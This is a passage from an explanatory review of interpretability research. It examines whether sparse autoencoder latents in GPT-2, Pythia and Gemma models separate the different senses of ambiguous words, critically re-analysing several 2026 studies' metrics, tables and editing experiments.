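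Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, collected literal and slang uses of the same words in English, Hebrew and Russian, such as "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire". They measured which SAE latents of Gemma 2 9B were active at those words. One latent in layer 20 identified slang with 96.6 per cent precision but was active on only 24 per cent of the slang uses. Another was active on more than 85 per cent of them, with much lower precision. Because the information was spread over many latents, a test limited to the strongest one could easily miss it. Slang is a category that covers many words, though, and a single latent may more easily separate two senses of one word.

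The strongest latent can also change when the word's meaning stays the same. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two latents in an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one active on *the* and the other mostly on possessives such as *whose*. They were rarely active together, yet their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in similar ways. If an SAE used one such latent for some occurrences of *space* and the other for the rest, PS-Eval would treat the two latents as entirely different.

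Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may be unrelated to the word's meaning. They used the logit lens to convert the directions of some of these latents into next-word predictions. For *space*, one latent's predictions included *flight*, *shuttle* and *gravity*, and the other's included *Layout*, *occupied* and *vacated*. The results for *ball* were less convincing. In a sentence about a formal dance, the strongest latent's top prediction was *oons*, which would complete *balloons*.

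They also found that the cosine distance between two senses of a word was larger in the full sets of latents than in the model's original activations. But they compared only pairs with different meanings. Two sparse vectors can be far apart because different latents happen to be active, so the comparison would need pairs with the same meaning as a control.

### Dictionary size and activation function

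For most of their experiments, Minegishi and colleagues trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Larger dictionaries generally did better:

| Latents | Multiple of 768 | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 8 | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| 12,288 | 16 | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| 24,576 | 32 | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| 49,152 | 64 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 98,304 | 128 | 65.8% | 66.9% |

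They concluded that the gains level off at about 64 times the original dimensions. This fits the results for layer 4, but accuracy in layer 6 was still rising at 128 times. With 1,112 pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the differences between the two largest sizes could be due to chance.

They also compared three activation functions, the rules that decide which latents are active: ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, which sets everything below a positive threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Many researchers prefer JumpReLU and TopK because they reconstruct activations better for a given number of active latents. On PS-Eval, ReLU had the highest F1. The figures for layer 4 are below, together with what an SAE would score if a word's strongest latent never changed:

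| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| JumpReLU, initial threshold 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| TopK, *k* = 384 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| TopK, *k* = 96 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Same latent for every pair | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The JumpReLU SAE scored the same as the useless baseline because its strongest latent almost never changed. The TopK SAEs scored slightly lower, but F1 understates the performance of the one with *k* = 384. F1 gives no credit when a pair with different meanings correctly produces different strongest latents, which happened for about 73 per cent of such pairs in this SAE. Its overall accuracy works out at 67 per cent. The published figures for ReLU don't quite agree, since its accuracy is 66 per cent in the results by dictionary size but 72 per cent when calculated from the F1 and recall above. The figures still show that JumpReLU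 did badly in this setting, but the gap between ReLU and TopK depends on the measure and on *k*.

These SAEs were also unusually dense. The ReLU version had an average of 531 active latents per activation, compared with 35 to 44 in the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues. With so many active, the strongest latent may account for only a small part of the activation. The ranking of activation functions might therefore differ in the sparser SAEs that researchers normally use.

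Another weakness is that Minegishi and colleagues by default trained the SAEs on sentences from Word-in-Context, which is also the source of the test. Much of an SAE's dictionary can end up representing the test words when it is trained on such a narrow set of sentences. When they trained on RedPajama, a general collection of text, recall was higher and precision lower at all three dictionary sizes they compared. The strongest latent also changed less often, as one would expect if general-purpose SAEs have fewer latents available for the senses of each test word.

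### Layers, attention and a random SAE

Minegishi and colleagues also used PS-Eval to find where GPT-2 separates senses. Specificity rose from about the sixth layer. Within layer 4, it was higher for the output of the attention heads than for that of the neurons or the whole layer. They inferred that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish a word's senses.

Both conclusions are plausible, since attention brings context to a word and several studies of activations found that senses separate more in later layers. But specificity is weak evidence for them because an SAE that picks its strongest latent at random gets the highest score. Minegishi and colleagues calculated this themselves, but overstated how rarely two random choices from 24,576 latents coincide. At the correct rate of once in 24,576 pairs, specificity is still almost 1, recall is almost 0 and accuracy is 50 per cent.

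An increase in specificity is progress only if recall does not fall. For the ReLU SAE, recall fell from 0.90 in layer 4 to 0.81 in layer 6, so the strongest latent also changed more often when the meaning stayed the same. Accuracy fell by about two points in the results broken down by dictionary size, but rose by about one point when calculated from F1 and recall. The attention SAE also had higher specificity but lower F1. Some of the apparent separation between senses may occur because the strongest latent varies between sentences for reasons unrelated to the word's sense.

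### Latents that respond to both senses

Ait Hou and Hwa counted all the latents that were regularly active for a word, using the same 407 ambiguous words from SemCor as in their study of neurons. A latent counted as active if it responded in more than 30 per cent of the sentences for at least one sense. It counted as sense-blind if it responded to both senses and its average activations for them differed by less than half a standard deviation. They examined public SAEs for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents:

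| Layer | Active latents per word, 32,000 | Sense-blind latents per word, 32,000 | Sense-blind share, 32,000 | Sense-blind share, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 10.4 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 7.4 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 4.3 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 2.7 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In an SAE for Pythia-410M with 65,000 latents, 19 to 36 per cent of the latents active for an ambiguous word were sense-blind. Across the models, the range was roughly 18 to 36 per cent, and a dictionary four times larger made little difference.

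Ait Hou and Hwa describe these latents as blending the senses and conclude that SAEs do not solve the problem. But a dictionary that separates the senses perfectly can have a similar share of sense-blind latents. In the solution with one latent for the form *bank* and one for each of its two senses, the form latent is sense-blind, so the share is one in three, or 33 per cent. Testing whether the senses are blended would require checking whether any of the other active latents distinguish them. In layer 8 there were about 16 others per word, and Ait Hou and Hwa don't report how many were specific to one sense.

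These other latents may not all separate the senses. A latent with a difference of 0.6 standard deviations is not labeled sense-blind, although its activations for the two senses overlap heavily. With only about ten sentences per sense, some latents whose activations don't depend on the sense will also exceed 0.5 by chance. The share of sense-blind latents is therefore a rough measure that could be too high or too low.

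Some of the failure to distinguish a word's senses must come from the language model rather than the SAE. Ait Hou and Hwa measured the activation at the ambiguous word in its original sentence. GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right, so that activation can't reflect words that come later, which may be the ones that reveal the sense.

Other evidence suggests that latents carry more than word form. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that a classifier identified parts of speech from SAE latents with 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.54 for a control classifier trained on random labels. The study concludes that word identity plays only a minor role in this result. However, grammar may be easier to recover than sense because many different words share a part of speech.

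### Latent 5132

Ait Hou and Hwa give the example of latent 5132, in layer 8 of the smaller GPT-2 SAE, which was sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words, including *foot*, *church*, *kick*, *dance* and *cell*. An automatic labelling program had described it as responding to intensifying adjectives and adverbs about sound or scale, but it was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, far too many for such a narrow category.

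They conclude that the latent represents word form. The evidence supports their criticism of the label, but not this conclusion. A detector for the word form *church* should respond to *church* in all its senses and much less to *kick*. A latent that responds to hundreds of unrelated words gives very little information about which word is present.

A latent that is active on a random 47.5 per cent of inputs would produce similar results. With ten sentences for each sense, it would have a 78 per cent chance of being active in more than three for any one sense, and its averages for the two senses would have about a 70 per cent chance of differing by less than half a standard deviation. It would count as sense-blind for about 175 words if it had to be active in more than 30 per cent of the sentences for both senses, or about 270 if one sense were enough. The observed number, 232, is between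 the two.

This doesn't prove that latent 5132 is random, since it might respond to the length of a text, a word's position or some common grammatical property. To show that it detects word form, one would have to find that its activation varies much more between words than between sentences with the same word. Ait Hou and Hwa used this kind of check to find form detectors among neurons.

Latent 5132 also affects the overall figures. In layer 8, the 407 words have an average of 2.7 sense-blind latents each, or about 1,100 cases in total, and this latent alone would account for about a fifth of them. A few such latents could keep the sense-blind share high in dictionaries of any size.

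Zhang and Wang found that, in a typical SAE, the ten latents that were active most often supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input. In some SAEs they supplied more than 30 per cent. Across more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang also had a language model read a description of a latent and rank three texts by how strongly each activated it. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of latents that carried the most activation, and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest. The gap is small and did not appear in every type of SAE, but it suggests checking the most active latents separately before relying on an average.

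### Whether larger dictionaries help

Minegishi and colleagues found that larger dictionaries separate senses better, while Ait Hou and Hwa found almost no change. These findings conflict little, because most of the improvement on PS-Eval came at sizes below 32,000 latents, which Ait Hou and Hwa did not test. Between 24,576 and 98,304 latents, PS-Eval accuracy in layer 4 went from 65.9 to 65.8 per cent. In layer 6 it rose by about three points, which is the only result that conflicts with Ait Hou and Hwa's.

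The studies also differ in ways that could produce different results at the same size:

| | Minegishi and colleagues | Ait Hou and Hwa |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Pairs whose strongest latent fits the label | Share of a word's active latents that ignore the sense |
| Where they measure | At the repeated word, after the sentence | At the word in its original sentence |
| SAEs | Trained mainly on Word-in-Context | Public SAEs, trained beforehand |

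The difference in what the two measures count probably matters most. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for the form *bank* and another that blends its two senses. If a larger dictionary adds latents for "*bank*, lender" and "*bank*, riverside", and these become the strongest, PS-Eval accuracy will rise. But the share of sense-blind latents may hardly change if the form latent and some frequently active latents remain. Conversely, PS-Eval accuracy falls if a larger dictionary splits the lender sense into latents for financial news and legal documents, because two uses with the same meaning then have different strongest latents. The count of sense-blind latents doesn't penalize this split.

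Where in the sentence activations are measured also matters, because a larger dictionary can't help with SemCor sentences in which the words that clarify the ambiguous word come after it.

Training on Word-in-Context could also exaggerate the benefit of a larger SAE. When the training text consists mainly of example sentences for ambiguous words, distinguishing their senses reduces the reconstruction error more than it would in ordinary text. A general-purpose SAE might use the extra latents for names, phrases or computer code instead. Researchers could separate these explanations by running both measures on the same SAEs, taking the activation once at the original word and once at a repeated one.

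### A penalty on latents that can be rebuilt

Another approach is to change what the SAE learns. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the directions of a finished SAE to divide latents into parts. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two together and penalises the main SAE for every latent that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. The penalty for a latent with direction d is

p = exp(−|d − d̂|² / σ²)

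where d̂ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the direction and σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. A perfect reconstruction gives a penalty of 1, and a very poor one gives a penalty close to 0. The main SAE's loss includes the average penalty over all latents, multiplied by a weight. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE keeps adapting to the new directions.

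The penalty is meant to make latents less like combinations of shared parts. The objective contains no information about words or senses, so any separation of senses would be a by-product. The penalty might discourage sense-specific latents as easily as favour them, because "*bank*, lender" and "*bank*, riverside" both contain the form *bank*, which the meta-SAE could learn as a shared part.

Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents in the main SAE and 1,800 in the meta-SAE. The best of nine settings reduced the average co-occurrence of latents by 7.5 per cent compared with an ordinary SAE. Levinson measured co-occurrence with the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between whether one latent is on and whether another is. The strongest of the three penalty weights increased co-occurrence.

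The baseline for this figure is uncertain. The ordinary SAE in the comparison had an average phi of 0.00227, but Levinson reports an average of 0.00215 for four other ordinary SAEs, which differed little from one another. If the figures are comparable, the new SAE's value of about 0.00210 is only 2 per cent below theirs.

In the interpretability test, a language model received a description of a latent and had to distinguish a real example of text that activates it from one with the key words replaced. Scores range from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The average score rose by 7.6 per cent, from 0.230 to 0.248, which corresponds to a rise in correct choices from about 61.5 to 62.4 per cent. The new SAE scored higher for 51.6 per cent of matched latents. With more than 20,000 pairs, the difference is statistically clear but small.

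The method also made reconstruction worse, raising squared error by 9.3 per cent. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the ordinary SAE. A gentler setting reduced co-occurrence by 3.5 per cent and raised squared error by only 1.8 per cent.

### The splits of *too*, *let* and *cookies*

The evidence about word senses consists of a few examples. Levinson looked for latents in the ordinary SAE that often occurred together with several latents in the new one:

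| Word | Model | Score of the single latent | Latents in the new SAE, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *too* | GPT-2 Large | 0.73 | excess (0.68), "also" (0.17) |
| *let* | GPT-2 Large | 0.64 | suggestion (0.65), change of topic (0.27), permission (0.50) |
| *cookies* | Gemma 2 9B | 0.49 | food (0.55), web privacy (0.35 and 0.54) |
| *flash* | Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | sudden event (0.36), Adobe software (0.73) |

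The descriptions are reasonable, and *cookies* and *flash* are the kind of words an SAE should split if it separates senses. But only four of the ten narrower latents scored higher than the latent they replaced, so the examples don't clearly show the gain in interpretability seen in the average.

The split of *cookies* is also less clean than the descriptions suggest. The single latent has a phi coefficient of 0.741 with the food latent and 0.875 with one of the web latents. Phi is a correlation, so it obeys the same limit as the cosines between *plant*, *factory* and *flower* in the early word vectors. Two latents that both correlate so strongly with a third must correlate with each other, here by at least

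0.741 × 0.875 − √(1 − 0.741²) × √(1 − 0.875²) ≈ 0.32

If the two latents are active equally often, at least about a third of each one's activations must overlap with the other's. The food latent may be weaker in sentences about browsers, but it can't be absent from all of them. For *too*, the same calculation gives a minimum overlap of 0.14. The figures for *let* and *flash* are compatible with latents that are never active together.

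Chosen examples can show that a split is possible, but not that the penalty makes splits more common. The search started from latents in the ordinary SAE and looked for several counterparts in the new one. A search in the opposite direction might find words that the ordinary SAE divides and the new SAE blends. Two ordinary SAEs with different random starting points would probably also yield some splits, just as about a third of Arora and colleagues' atoms changed between runs. A stronger test would compare the ordinary and new SAEs on a fixed list of words labelled by sense.

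The evidence from Gemma 2 9B is particularly tentative because its SAEs had not finished training when Levinson compared the settings, and the effects on co-occurrence were small and mixed. However, the preferred setting raised the interpretability score by 8.6 per cent in a sample of about 1,000 latents.

### Concepts broader than word senses

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAEs directly with the activations of the models they were trained on. Their concepts were parts of speech, types of named entity, news topics, emotions and categories of encyclopedia article. They measured how differently each neuron or latent responds to the concepts in a set. With *k* concepts, the score is

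S = √( [H(average distribution) − average of H(each distribution)] / log₂ k )

Each distribution describes the activation values for one concept, and H is its entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. The score S is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a latent that can only be on or off, S is 0.35 if it is on for 60 per cent of one concept's inputs and 20 per cent of another's, and 0.63 if the shares are 90 and 20 per cent.

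The averages for Gemma 2 2B were as follows:

| Concepts | Original activations | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The SAEs separated every set of concepts better than the original activations did, and the larger SAE performed best. However, Fereidouni and colleagues give a latent the maximum score of 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept, so a latent that is active only once always gets that score. Larger dictionaries tend to contain more rarely active latents, so part of the advantage might come from this scoring rule.

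A second measure avoids that problem by using only the 80 neurons or latents with the highest average activation for each concept. About 38 per cent of the original model's neurons in these groups were common to all four parts of speech, compared with about 18 per cent of the latents in the smaller SAE, so the SAE reduced the overlap by about half.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to word senses. Sports news and business news differ in many words, but two passages that use *bank* in different senses share their most prominent word. The encouraging result for parts of speech is more relevant because it concerns individual words, but nouns and verbs usually appear in different grammatical contexts, and two noun senses of the same word may not.

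### When a change spills over to another sense

A latent or neuron that responds to both senses of a word is most likely to cause trouble when researchers use it to change a model. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this with ROME, a method that edits a model's knowledge by altering some of its weights. They tried to change a model's prediction for one sense of a word without affecting the other.

Limiting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised selectivity from 0.519 to 0.540, while limiting it to sense-blind neurons lowered selectivity to 0.512. Choosing sense-selective neurons helped most in layer 7, where selectivity rose by 0.046. These results are direct evidence that edits can spill over to another sense and that the choice of neurons matters. But standard editing was only slightly more selective than editing the sense-blind neurons alone, and choosing better neurons removed little of the spillover.

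Disabling neurons for individual words had a similar effect. For *match*, disabling the sense-blind neurons in one layer affected both senses about equally, while disabling the sense-selective ones was 5.5 times as targeted. For *light*, it was 12 times as targeted. Ait Hou and Hwa reasonably expect sense-blind SAE latents to cause the same trouble when researchers use them to steer a model, but they ran these experiments only on neurons.

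Fereidouni and colleagues did intervene on SAE latents, though for their broader concepts. In the 65,000-latent SAE with the fewest active latents, they switched off the most active latents for one part of speech, and accuracy fell by 67.6 percentage points both for that part of speech and for the others. They also tried reducing each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept, which lowered accuracy by 58.1 points for the target and 27.8 for the rest. This second method was more selective with SAE latents than with the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while switching off was more selective with latents in only 19 of 40.

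The same approach might work for ambiguous words. If a latent for *bank* is usually stronger in sentences about lenders than in those about riversides, reducing only its stronger activations would damage the river sense less than switching the latent off. This wouldn't help if the latent's activation were unrelated to the word's sense.

The sense tests in these studies used no model newer than Gemma 2, from 2024. PS-Eval covered GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and Ait Hou and Hwa examined SAEs only for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Two other studies included newer models, but neither tested whether latents separate the senses of a word. Fereidouni and colleagues repeated their work on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where SAEs again allowed more selective changes in most cases. Zhang and Wang extended their analysis to Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.
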